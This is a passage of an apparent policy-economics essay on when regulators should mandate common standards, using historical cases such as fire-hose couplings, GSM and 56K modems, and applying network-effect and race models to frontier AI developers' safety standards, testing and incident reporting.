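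Fire chiefs had been trying to standardize hose couplings for 30 years. The Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings and Fittings for Public Fire Service* (1914) recounts that their first national convention called for a standard coupling in 1873. They agreed on eight threads to the inch in 1875, six in 1879 and 7½ in 1891, but few cities followed any of these recommendations. In 1878 the chiefs proposed a bill in Congress with penalties for cities that didn't comply, and in 1880 they appealed to state legislatures.

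After the fire, the National Fire Protection Association, an industry body, adopted 7½ threads as a voluntary national standard in 1905. The Bureau and others thought six threads were mechanically better, but the association chose 7½ because cities could cheaply convert over 70 per cent of their existing ordinary 2½-inch couplings to it.

Adoption was slow. In 1914, 287 of 8,000 cities and towns had couplings and hydrants that met the standard. By 1917, 897 had agreed to adopt it but only 390 were using it, and by 1924 the number had reached 700. In 2004, a century after the fire, Seck and Evans found fully standard hydrants in 18 of the 48 largest American cities.

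Cost doesn't explain this very well. St. Louis converted over 11,000 hydrant outlets for about $31,000, an average of $2.82 each. East St. Louis, across the river, soon followed because it depended on St. Louis for help in a major fire. When Springfield, Massachusetts, converted, three of its neighbours did too. Nearly all of a city's gain from a common coupling came from sharing it with places close enough to send fire engines.

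The 2004 figure understates how well fire crews can work together. About 40 of the 48 cities had standard connections for ordinary hoses, and many fell short only on the larger connection that supplies a fire engine. Districts near the big cities mostly used standard hydrants, and crews carried adaptors for the rest. But adaptors are not always enough. In 1991, engines with standard couplings couldn't connect to Oakland's three-inch outlets during a fire that killed 25 people and caused about $1.5 billion of damage. Oakland replaced its hydrants afterwards, as Baltimore had gradually done.

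Nobody knows how much of the damage in either fire resulted from the couplings, so the case can't show how much of it a mandate in 1905 would have prevented. But St. Louis's costs suggest that a mandate would have been cheap.

### Digital mobile telephones in Europe and America

A common standard lets mobile phone users use the same handset on other networks, including abroad. Network operators gain from larger production runs and a wider choice of suppliers. In 1982, the telecommunications authorities of 26 western European countries set up a group to design a shared digital system, which became GSM. According to *Intervention versus Inter-Platform Competition* (Friesenbichler, 2013), operators agreed in 1987 to launch it on 1 July 1991.

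The American regulator let several digital systems compete. Cabral and Kretschmer report that mobile telephones at first spread faster in Europe, at roughly comparable prices, and that Europeans could more easily use them away from home. They cite econometric studies by Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven and by Heli Koski and Kretschmer. The gap narrowed as the technology matured, and by the time Cabral and Kretschmer wrote, mobile telephones were about equally widespread in both markets and roaming was nearly seamless in each.

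GSM grew from 10 million subscribers in 1995 to over a billion in 2003, according to the GSM Association, which promotes the standard. But competition in America also had a benefit. Code-division multiple access (CDMA), a method that lets many telephones share the same frequencies, won the contest there, and the main third-generation systems in both regions then used it. Europe had the early benefits of a common standard and later used a technology that had been proven elsewhere. If every government had mandated GSM, CDMA might never have been proven in a large market.

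The comparison involves only two large markets, which differed in more than their standards. American subscribers, for instance, generally paid to receive calls, while Europeans usually didn't. Friesenbichler also attributes the success of Europe's policy partly to a coalition that ranged from handset makers to network operators and reached decisions by consensus. An official standard imposed without that support might have done much worse.

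A regulator who judged early mandates by GSM alone would be far too optimistic. China's government co-funded another mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, which won international approval in 1999, but commercial service began only nine years later. Handsets did little more than make and receive calls, and subsidies to favoured manufacturers weakened competition. Friesenbichler adds that attempts to repeat GSM's success with other official standards have failed.

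Friesenbichler also thinks that no company would have invested enough in research to develop a comparable system without Europe's commitment to one standard. Cabral and Salant argue the opposite, that companies do more research when their standards differ. Both could be right about different stages, since a mandate may make it safe to invest in a standard while removing the incentive to look for a replacement. The history of GSM and CDMA is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

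### 56K modems

In early 1997, two groups of manufacturers began selling modems that could receive data over a telephone line at 56 kilobits per second, compared with 33 for older models. Their standards, X2 and K56Flex, performed about equally well but were incompatible. A customer whose internet provider used the other standard got no more than the old speed. Customers therefore wanted more providers to use their standard, and providers wanted more customers to use theirs.

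*Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) reports that by October 1997 just over half of internet providers had upgraded, but neither standard led and none of the largest providers had chosen one. Consumers bought fewer modems than manufacturers had expected. In February 1998, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations body that writes technical standards but cannot enforce them, announced agreement on a common standard, V.90. It combined technology from both rival standards, and owners could convert existing modems with new software. Sales then rose sharply.

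Most models of network effects predict that a market with competing standards will quickly tip towards one of them. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, explains why it might not. A provider that joins the leading standard may reach more customers, but one that joins the rival standard faces less competition for its customers.

In Rysman's model, a provider earns µ/(n + 1)² in each period, where µ is the level of demand on its standard and n is the number of providers using it. In his example, enthusiasts bring each standard a demand of 0.5, and the undecided majority would add 1 to whichever standard it joined. While the majority waits, a provider alone on a standard earns 0.5/4 = 0.125, but two providers sharing one earn only 0.5/9 = 0.056 each, so the second provider does better on the other standard. If the majority had already joined the leading standard, two providers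 sharing it would each earn 1.5/9 = 0.167, and the second provider would join too.

Providers split between standards because customers are waiting, and the split keeps customers waiting. The model also allows a better outcome, in which customers join whichever standard gets a small lead and providers follow them. It doesn't determine which outcome will occur, but the delay is impossible with only one standard, so Rysman observes that a planner could end it by eliminating one of the competing standards.

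In a later study, published in 2006, Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Rysman looked at where providers adopted each standard. According to Simcoe and Watson's summary, competing providers in local markets tended to split about evenly between the two standards. If adopters had mainly wanted to match their neighbours, most providers in a given town would have chosen the same standard. The even split suggests that small providers used incompatibility to stand out.

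The rise in sales after V.90 has no comparison group, and prices and demand for internet access were also changing, so the common standard may not explain all of it. The stalemate was also short. The ITU had expected to take two years but finished well ahead of schedule, partly because the manufacturers wanted an agreement. US Robotics, the company behind X2, got much of its technology into V.90 and so had less reason to hold out.

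### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which set operating standards and sent teams to check whether members met them. INPO could not fine a company or close a plant, but it reported weak performance to the chief executives of other operators, and a poor rating could raise a plant's insurance premium.

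Because the operators shared a reputation, they had a strong reason to enforce safety on one another. Each benefited when the others were careful, even if they followed different procedures.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But the federal regulator also tightened its requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience, so the trend doesn't measure INPO's effect. The case is also weak evidence of what an industry would do without a regulator, because the government could close a plant that ignored INPO's warnings.

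### Whether markets get stuck with bad standards

The fear that markets will lock in a bad standard owes much to David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the Navy's experiments were badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. They pointed to a 1956 government trial in which typists who switched to Dvorak's layout did no better than QWERTY typists who received extra training. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly better than QWERTY, or no better, the most famous example of lock-in is not a market failure.

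Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish three ways the past can influence a choice, as Spulber (2008) explains in *Unlocking Technology*. People may choose sensibly given what they already own. They may choose sensibly given what they know, and later regret it. Or they may stay on a worse path even though a better one is known and feasible. Only in the last case has the market made a mistake that a government could have corrected at the time.

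The choice of 7½ threads per inch for fire hoses belongs to the first kind. Six threads may have been stronger, but most cities already owned couplings closer to 7½. Europe's choice of GSM, if it was a mistake at all, was of the second kind, because nobody knew in 1987 how well CDMA would perform. Hydrants that don't fit a neighbouring city's hoses come closest to the third kind, because fire chiefs had known the remedy since the 1870s and St. Louis later showed that it was affordable.

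Spulber doubts that the third kind is common. He argues that a small group of adopters can negotiate a common choice, while firms can coordinate large numbers of consumers. He also argues that network effects matter mainly in information technology, communications and some electronics, where companies have good reasons to make their products work together. He cites the European Commission's fear that Microsoft's media player would dominate its market, which proved wrong as Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes grew.

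Couplers and fire hoses are clear exceptions to his claim about industries. His claim about negotiation has held up better. In 1886, southern railways converted about 13,000 miles of track to a width compatible with the northern network, most of it within two months. Simcoe and Watson credit a cartel of southern carriers, which persuaded reluctant railways that all their neighbours would switch. But the cartel also kept freight rates from falling. A study they cite estimates that conversion under competition would have cut rates by 27 per cent on the routes it examined.

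Governments can also cause lock-in, and even a temporary intervention can have permanent effects, whether or not officials chose well. Cabral and Kretschmer describe how the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, which helped that design dominate civilian nuclear power, although one study they cite reports that experts consider it inferior. In another of their examples, the US Department of Agriculture supported one method of pest control for a limited time, and farmers kept using it afterwards, apparently with the best available result.

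Even if Spulber is right that markets rarely lock in inferior technology, they can still fail to settle on a common standard. Simcoe and Watson illustrate this with three players who each prefer a different standard. Each player receives a payoff of 2 for every player on its standard, including itself, and another 3 if the standard is its favourite. If all three choose their favourites, each gets 2 + 3 = 5. A player who switches alone to another's standard gets 2 × 2 = 4, so nobody switches. Yet all three would be better off sharing any one of the standards, since two would get 6 and the third would get 9.

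All the players would be better off if they coordinated, even though none of the three standards is inferior and past investment doesn't prevent anyone from switching. One player could bring the others together by publicly committing to its favourite standard, provided that the others expected everyone to follow. Alternatively, anyone could pay one player slightly more than 1 to join another, so that it would get just over 5 instead of 5. The last player would then follow because joining the other two is worth 6.

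The modem market had this kind of problem. X2 and K56Flex were about equally good, so evidence that markets usually avoid bad technology would not have helped customers who were waiting to see which would win. Spulber's argument is a good reason for regulators to be modest about their ability to pick the best standard, but a much weaker reason to leave adopters divided when a meeting, a small payment or a public commitment could get them onto the same one.

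### Which model fits each case

Railway couplers are the closest match to Auriol and Benaïm's aversion to incompatibility. Mixing types endangered workers, and the law sped up convergence on one. The law's timing is closer to Choi's model, in which users try several technologies before settling on one. But Choi counts only the costs to users, which here were the railways. Much of the harm from the long trial fell on trainmen. According to ASME, coupling accidents killed 300 people in 1888 alone. A regulator who counted this harm would have intervened sooner, perhaps as soon as the railways had agreed on a design.

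Fire hoses also look like a case of aversion, but the market has not converged on one standard in a century. Adopters in Auriol and Benaïm's model care about a standard's share of the whole market, whereas a city cares about which couplings its neighbours use. The country therefore contains many small networks that can each settle on a different coupling, and adaptors reduce the pressure to change. Farrell and Saloner's result that talking removes inertia among firms that agree didn't hold for the fire chiefs either. The chiefs agreed they needed a standard but kept changing their minds about which one, and their resolutions didn't bind the cities that would have to pay.

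Cabral and Kretschmer's contrast between impatient and patient regulators explains the results in mobile telephones better than it explains the policies. Europe served early users well, and competition between standards in America produced the technology that later users needed. But an impatient regulator, in their account, supports the leading standard, and a patient one helps the standard that is behind. Europe acted before there was a leader, and the American regulator helped no standard. They conclude that either one government made a mistake or the two valued early users differently.

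The modem market doesn't fit Auriol and Benaïm's model or Cabral and Kretschmer's, because in both every adopter picks a standard on arrival. Farrell and Saloner let firms wait, but the firms in their model want to end up on the same standard. Rysman's model adds providers who profit from using a different standard than their competitors. Because of that incentive, agreement among manufacturers helped more than leaving the choice to providers would have. A regulator who sees an evenly divided market should therefore check whether some adopters benefit from the division before concluding that adopters tolerate incompatibility.

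Nuclear operators gained mainly a market-size benefit, which normally encourages free-riding. A common standard would therefore not have been enough without inspections and consequences for poor performance. INPO provided both, and because it inspected plants the same way, chief executives could see which plant was putting the rest at risk.

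## How frontier developers differ from the adopters in the models

In most models of standards, adopters are numerous and small. Each chooses once between fixed standards, considers only the present, and cannot follow more than one. Exceptions include Farrell and Saloner's firms, which look ahead, and Rysman's internet providers, which compete for customers. Frontier developers differ from the typical adopter in nearly all of these respects at once, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

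| Assumption in most models | Frontier developers | Effect on the case for an early mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters are many and small | There are only a handful | Weaker, because a few companies can agree |
| They consider only the present | They plan for rivals' moves and future laws | Weaker, if a regulator can credibly announce a later mandate |
| They cannot change the standards | They write their own frameworks and help draft official standards | Stronger for bringing them together, weaker for mandating a text they propose |
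| Each follows one standard | Each can follow several | Weaker, unless the standards conflict |
| Each chooses once | Each chooses again at every release | Weaker under neutrality, stronger under aversion |
| They are not rivals | They compete for customers and for the technical lead | Stronger for a minimum duty, mixed for a common standard |
| Only adopters' welfare counts | Their accidents can harm anyone | Stronger for a minimum duty |

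### Agreement among eight companies

If eight developers are divided between two standards, one switch moves the shares by 12.5 percentage points. Among 1,000 adopters, it moves them by 0.1 points. This difference matters most under aversion to incompatibility. In the earlier example, the better standard, A, is worth 1.2x² at a share of x, B is worth y² at a share of y, and the tipping point is 45.5 per cent. If three of the eight developers use A and one more switches to it, A's share rises from 37.5 to 50 per cent, past the tipping point. Among 1,000 adopters with the same starting shares, 80 would have to switch.

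Ignoring differences in taste, a developer on B gets (5/8)² = 0.39 and would get 1.2 × (4/8)² = 0.30 by moving to A alone. If two moved together, each would get 1.2 × (5/8)² = 0.47, and the three still on B would then gain by following. An agreement between two companies could therefore bring all eight onto the better standard. In the market of 1,000, 196 adopters would have to move together to benefit.

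A single developer might be enough to start the switch if it looked ahead. After its move, each developer still on B would get 0.25 by staying and 0.47 by following. The first mover could expect to end up with 1.2 after a brief loss of 0.09. So when developers agree on which standard is better, a regulator has less reason to mandate it early, because one or two of them can start the switch themselves.

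The models' long-run predictions are also unreliable when there are few adopters. When adopters gain nothing from sharing a standard, and A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1, A's share of a large market settles at 54.5 per cent. A has about a 0.2 per cent chance of attracting fewer than half of 1,000 adopters, but a 27 per cent chance of attracting fewer than half of eight. A regulator can therefore infer very little about which standard is better from a five-to-three split among developers.

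Eight companies can agree on a standard easily, but the one they choose could be weak. The railways in the American South that cooperated to convert their tracks also cooperated to keep freight rates up.

### Developers who look ahead

If companies are forward-looking, a regulator can influence their choices today by announcing a future mandate. Suppose that standard B is worth 1 more a year to a developer than standard A, and that switching later would cost 3. If the developer expects a mandate for A in two years, choosing B now would gain it 2 and then cost it 3, so it chooses A. If the mandate is four years away, B would gain it 4 before the switch, so it chooses B.

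The developer must also believe the announcement. With a mandate due in two years, it will choose A only if it thinks the regulator is more than 67 per cent likely to go through with the mandate. Governments often postpone technology rules, so this condition is hard to meet. A credible date can still achieve much of what an early mandate would, while leaving time to correct the text. However, developers' choices then no longer show which standard they prefer, because they are preparing for the law.

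### Developers who write the standards

Each frontier developer with its own safety framework has trained its staff on that framework and would prefer a common standard that resembled it. Simcoe and Watson's example of three players with different favourites extends to eight developers. A developer gets a payoff of 2 for every company on its standard, including itself, and another 3 if the standard is its own. If all eight keep their own frameworks, each gets 5. A developer that moves alone to another's framework gets 4, so nobody moves. If all eight shared one company's framework, that company would get 19 and the others 16 each.

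All eight would gain from sharing any of these frameworks, but each would hold out for its own. A regulator could help by publishing a neutral text. If all eight expected one another to adopt it, each would get a payoff of 16. The regulator might not have to make the text compulsory.

Developers also influence official standards. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, point out that industry employees are heavily represented in the private bodies that write technical standards. This increases the risk of capture, in which an industry steers rules to its own advantage. They also see benefits in the process, because it draws on technical experts and because American law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection, which makes it less risky for rival laboratories to work together on safety.

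In Auriol and Benaïm's model, the two standards are given, so the worst a hasty regulator can do is pick the inferior one. When adopters draft the candidate standards, haste can also make the candidates worse. A developer whose models already pass a test has a reason to propose that test and to ask for a mandate before anyone develops a harder test. Developers' support for a mandate is therefore weak evidence that the mandated standard is good.

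### Following several standards at once

A developer that can follow two standards doesn't have to give up the benefits of one to get those of the other. Suppose each rival using a standard adds 0.2 to that standard's value for the developer, and five of its seven rivals use A while two use B. The developer then gains 1.0 from its rivals' adoption if it follows A, 0.4 if it follows B and 1.4 if it follows both. A developer already on A will add B if that costs less than 0.4, and one already on B will add A if that costs less than 1.0.

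Developers on the minority standard therefore have more reason to follow both. Once they do, auditors and customers who know only A can deal with every company. The only loss left is the duplicated work, so a common standard could save no more than that. If following a second standard cost each of the eight developers 0.3 per release, a common one would save them at most 2.4 in total. Any other case for mandating it would have to rest on benefits to the public or on the common standard having better contents.

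A developer cannot follow both standards if one forbids what the other requires. Following both also does little to help in an emergency, when officials need every company to define "serious incident" the same way.

### Choosing again at each release

In the earlier example of neutrality, standard A was 20 per cent better than B but rose very slowly from a 10 per cent share, because adopters in Auriol and Benaïm's model can never leave a standard. If every developer instead chose again at each release, the ratio of A's share to B's would grow by 20 per cent each time. A would reach half the market after about 12 releases, or four years at three releases a year. This would greatly weaken the case for mandating A to save time.

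Under aversion, repeated choice makes the market tip sooner. Suppose A is again 20 per cent better but starts with 40 per cent of the market, just below its tipping point. Its share after each of the next four releases would be about 35, 25, 12 and 2 per cent. At three releases a year, the better standard would almost disappear in 16 months. To prevent this, a regulator would have to act quickly. Developers could still agree to reverse the result later, since they would be free to choose again.

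In practice, switching standards is harder than this, because staff, software and auditors' training carry over from one release to the next. But a company can use a new release to drop a precaution that has become expensive. Anthropic has given up its commitment to pause. Companies can abandon a voluntary standard at any release if it no longer suits them, but a legal duty still applies.

### When rivals prefer different standards

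Network models usually assume that adopters want others to make the same choice, but rivals may prefer that others choose differently. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) describes two firms in one market that each choose between an innovative technology, H, and a conventional one, L. A firm that is alone in using its technology gets the full benefit, b_H or b_L, minus the cost of investment. If both choose the same technology, each gets only a fraction α of that benefit, and a low α means strong competition.

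In their simulations, α is 0.5, b_L is 2 and either investment costs 1. They use two values of b_H, which give these payoffs:

| Choices | b_H = 3 | b_H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose H | 0.5 each | 2 each |
| One chooses H, the other L | 2 for H, 1 for L | 5 for H, 1 for L |
| Both choose L | 0 each | 0 each |

When b_H is 3, a firm whose rival has chosen H earns 1 from L and 0.5 from H, so the two firms choose differently. When b_H is 6, it earns 2 from H and 1 from L, so both choose H, although they would earn more in total by choosing differently. The outcome changes at b_H = 4. In general, firms choose differently when b_L − c_L is greater than αb_H − c_H, where c_L and c_H are the investment costs.

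Ogbo and colleagues' game is about products, but it could also describe a safety standard that wins customers. Suppose H is a strict standard that hospitals and banks prefer, and L is a looser one that satisfies less cautious buyers. Developers who all met the strict standard would have to share the cautious customers. The game leaves out the benefits of using the same standard as other developers, such as cheaper auditors. If sharing a standard added w to each firm's payoff, both would choose H in the first case only if w were above 0.5. Hardly any customer would choose a supplier by the format in which it reports incidents to a regulator, so the objection that developers would have to share customers mostly doesn't apply to a common reporting format.

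With b_H at 3, a mandate for H would reduce the firms' combined profit from 3 to 1, so it would be worthwhile only if customers and the public gained more than 2. With b_H at 6, both firms would choose H without a mandate.

Ogbo and colleagues also let the firms agree in advance to choose different technologies, with the firm on H compensating the other. When b_H is 3 and arranging the agreement costs 1 in total, each firm gets 1, twice what it would get if both chose H. In simulations with 100 firms, rewarding those that kept such agreements generally worked better than punishing those that broke them, though punishment did slightly better in parts of the b_H = 6 case. More important for a regulator, these incentives help firms coordinate on different technologies. Letting developers negotiate won't necessarily produce a common standard, and it may help them divide the market.

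### Standards that slow their adopters

Some safety standards slow a developer down as well as costing it money. A company that tests a model for three more months may lose customers or its technical lead to a rival that doesn't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied this choice with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as competing companies, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6.

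The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an average of nine. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of that was the proportion of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

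The rules imply the following average payoffs for a company that makes the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a Safe rival | Unsafe, against a Safe rival | Safe, against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a company does better by always playing Safe than by always playing Unsafe if its rival is always Safe, but much worse if its rival is always Unsafe. The two companies are better off if both are always Safe, so a rule that binds both could help them. But each would still be tempted to cheat a little. In a nine-round race, a company that played Unsafe just once against a constantly Safe rival would win the prize with only a 6.7 per cent chance of a setback, raising its average payoff from 59 to about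 103. A standard that slows its adopters therefore needs inspection, even if every company would rather all comply than all race.

The experiment supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Participants played Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the clearest pattern was that participants responded to their rival. When the race was level and a participant had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

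The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just played Safe, each step a company was ahead reduced its odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for participants' first choices. For a participant who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Its best-supported implication for a standard is that companies need to see their rivals complying.

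Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same race in groups of two to five. In their version for larger groups, companies share a fixed market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each of them 1. If everyone plays Safe, each company's earnings per round fall as the market is split more ways, from 1 in a group of two to 0.33 in a group of three, zero in a group of four, and a loss of 0.2 in a group of five.

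Even so, the models' Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and behavior varied widely between models. Pham and colleagues also found that an agent could recall the rules well but track the state of the race badly. They call the results exploratory, and a regulator shouldn't use them to predict how companies would behave.

### When rivals can restrain one another

Being few and forward-looking can help developers slow down without a mandate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* identifies when two profit-maximizing companies can do so. In its model, α is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β is the rate at which profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of development. The danger of racing is summarized as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would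 make racing worth the same to the companies. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

Lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)
Upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Below the lower cutoff, companies that start level with each other, at the edge of what safety research can handle, cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. Between the cutoffs, racing and mutual restraint are both possible equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of circumstances is not. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9.

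In that example, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. It therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5 per cent. According to the paper's formulas, two level companies would each get 0.40 if both kept to the pace of safety research, and 0.3448 if both raced. Both would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

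In this middle range, a common rule on speed could move both companies from racing to an outcome they prefer, and each would then have a reason to stay there. Below the lower cutoff, they would go back to racing as soon as the regulator stopped enforcing the rule.

Restraint also requires each company to know what the other is doing. If capabilities stay hidden until a model is deployed, a company can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, a company that raced secretly for a year while its rival kept to the safe pace would gain a lead of six months at full speed. Common tests of unreleased models, or evaluators working inside the companies, would make restraint easier to sustain. This is a stronger argument for a common way of measuring capabilities than for common safeguards.

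In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these are results for one scenario, not forecasts.

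Gan's comparison with a rule on safety effort is more useful for choosing a standard. In the baseline, laboratories devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent, without limiting its speed, reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent. A standard that covered safeguards but not pace could therefore leave most of the danger in place even if every laboratory adopted it.

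Gan also finds that when one laboratory slows down to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. This supports an early mandate where the danger comes mainly from speed, but not requiring all developers to use one test or reporting format, unless the regulator needs that to check their pace.

### Harm to people outside the market

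Race models often count only what developers lose in a disaster. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, consider short races in which unsafe developers work faster but may lose all their gains. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and p is their chance of disaster, developers as a group prefer everyone to be unsafe whenever:

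1.5 × (1 − p) > 1

This is true if p, the chance of disaster, is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers tend to choose safety on their own. By this measure, regulation is needed only between those two values, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster would not justify any rule.

The conclusion is reasonable only if developers bear the whole loss. Suppose a safe race is worth 1 to developers and a disaster would also impose a loss of 10 on outsiders. Unsafe development would then be better overall only if 1.5 × (1 − p) − 10p were greater than 1, which requires p to be below about 4 per cent. If p is between 4 and 33 per cent, every developer could sincerely favour a standard that is much too weak for the public.

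Cimpeanu and colleagues also find less unsafe behaviour when a few players have far more connections than the rest, and suggest that a regulator could concentrate on an influential minority. They simulate populations of 100 to 1,024 players. Eight developers who all compete with one another are more like the evenly connected groups in these simulations, which don't show the same reduction in unsafe behaviour.

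*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) includes harm to society directly in its model. In the model, a system becomes better and safer the longer a company develops it, but the first company to release takes a larger share of the market. The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, but its example formulas help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of ignoring harm to outsiders.

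Suppose that quality after t years is 1 − e⁻ᵗ, harm is the square of the shortfall from perfect quality, companies discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and the first to release takes 60 per cent of the market. A company with no competitor would release after 2.40 years, at a quality of 0.91. If two companies competed, the first would release after 0.72 years, at a quality of 0.51, and the harm would be about 29 times as great. The best release time for society would be 2.64 years if harm had a weight of 1 in Qi's welfare formula, and 3.29 years if it had a weight of 10.

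Most of the premature release in this example comes from rivalry, which companies would like to escape. An agreement among them could remove that part. But they would still release too early for the public, because even a company without competitors doesn't count the harm to others. The gap grows from about three months to nearly eleven when society gives harm ten times the weight.

In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard set at the right level corrects both problems. Companies don't have to reach that quality by the same method, so the result again supports a minimum duty. A compulsory waiting period does worse than no rule if companies must stop improving a system once they submit it for review. With a wait of six months, they would submit after 0.22 years, and the quality of the released system would fall from 0.51 to 0.20. This result might not hold if companies could keep fixing faults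 during the review.

Developers may also spend less on safety than would be best for their own industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The provider, however, may invest less than would maximize either industry profits or market welfare, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. A standard that satisfied only model providers could therefore be too weak even for their business customers.

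### Whether a standard can bind the leaders

Standards may be better at raising the level of followers than at restraining the leading companies. Someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards raised this objection in a comment on O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung's essay. Good practice usually develops among the leading companies, and standards then spread it to everyone else, so a standard has little effect on the leaders because they already do what it requires.

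This is a serious limitation if the most capable models are also the most dangerous. If the leading developer accounted for 60 per cent of the total risk, a standard that halved the risk from every other company would reduce the total by only 20 per cent.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose first identifying the best available safety measures and then ensuring that frontier companies adopt them, for instance through a legal mandate. This answers part of the objection. A mandate can bind a leading company that knows how to be safer but holds back because of cost or competition, and it can stop a leader from abandoning a precaution it already takes. Leaders could plausibly hold back or abandon precautions in this way, since Anthropic and OpenAI tie some of their safeguards to their rivals' conduct.

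A mandate does less when nobody yet knows which measures would work. The leader may be the only company with a model capable enough to reveal a new danger, and any standard written beforehand will omit it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that standards should also cover how a company looks for problems. Developers would have to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety issues, and could not conclude that a system was safe merely because it met every item on a checklist.

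## Choosing what to require and by what legal means

A regulator who wants a common standard must decide which layers of it to make the same for everyone and which to leave open. For AI models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, a rule might fix the terms in which developers report misuse, the test that measures a model's hacking ability, the level of protection a developer must reach, or the particular filter that blocks dangerous requests. In general, a common requirement is most useful for reports, where a bad choice is also easiest to correct, and least useful for filters, where a bad choice is hardest to correct.

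### What to make common

If eight developers report incidents in eight formats and ten agencies read the reports, each agency has to learn all eight, for a total of 80 learning tasks. With a common format, each developer and each agency learns it once, for a total of 18. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) suggests common formats for disclosing a model's test results and known limitations, and for warning its developer and other affected companies about a newly discovered flaw. A poor format does limited damage because software can usually convert old reports to a new format. But nobody can recover information that the old format left out, so a common format should include space for whatever its designers did not foresee.

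A common test lets buyers and officials compare models, but any danger it misses is missed for every developer, and developers may train their models to do well on it. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring one common test and letting each developer choose a second. If each test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a danger and the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent, but it would be higher if the tests used similar questions. Mueller and Yoo expect tests to differ by use, since a self-driving car and a system for medical diagnosis need very different checks. A common test therefore makes sense only for models that pose similar dangers.

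Requiring a common outcome stops developers from gaining an advantage by protecting the public less. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, call this performance-based regulation, because each company chooses how to reach the outcome. If the required level is too low, every developer can lawfully stop there, and if it is too high, useful models stay off the market. Mueller and Yoo think performance-based regulation suits air pollution, where a regulator can set a limit on emissions, better than AI, whose risks are hard to express as a number. They add that small companies may not know how to comply without more specific guidance.

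An outcome requirement depends on a good test, and even simple outcomes are hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filter fails on fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous requests, a tester would need about 30,000 such requests in a row without a failure. Even then, real attackers would try requests that the tester had not thought of.

When nobody can measure the outcome, a regulator can require a process. Under what Clark and Hadfield call management-based regulation, a company assesses its own risks and writes a plan for managing them, and the regulator penalizes it for having no plan or not following it. Anthropic prefers a similar approach, which specifies what a developer must show but leaves the method open. But a company can faithfully follow a bad plan, so someone independent must have the power to reject it.

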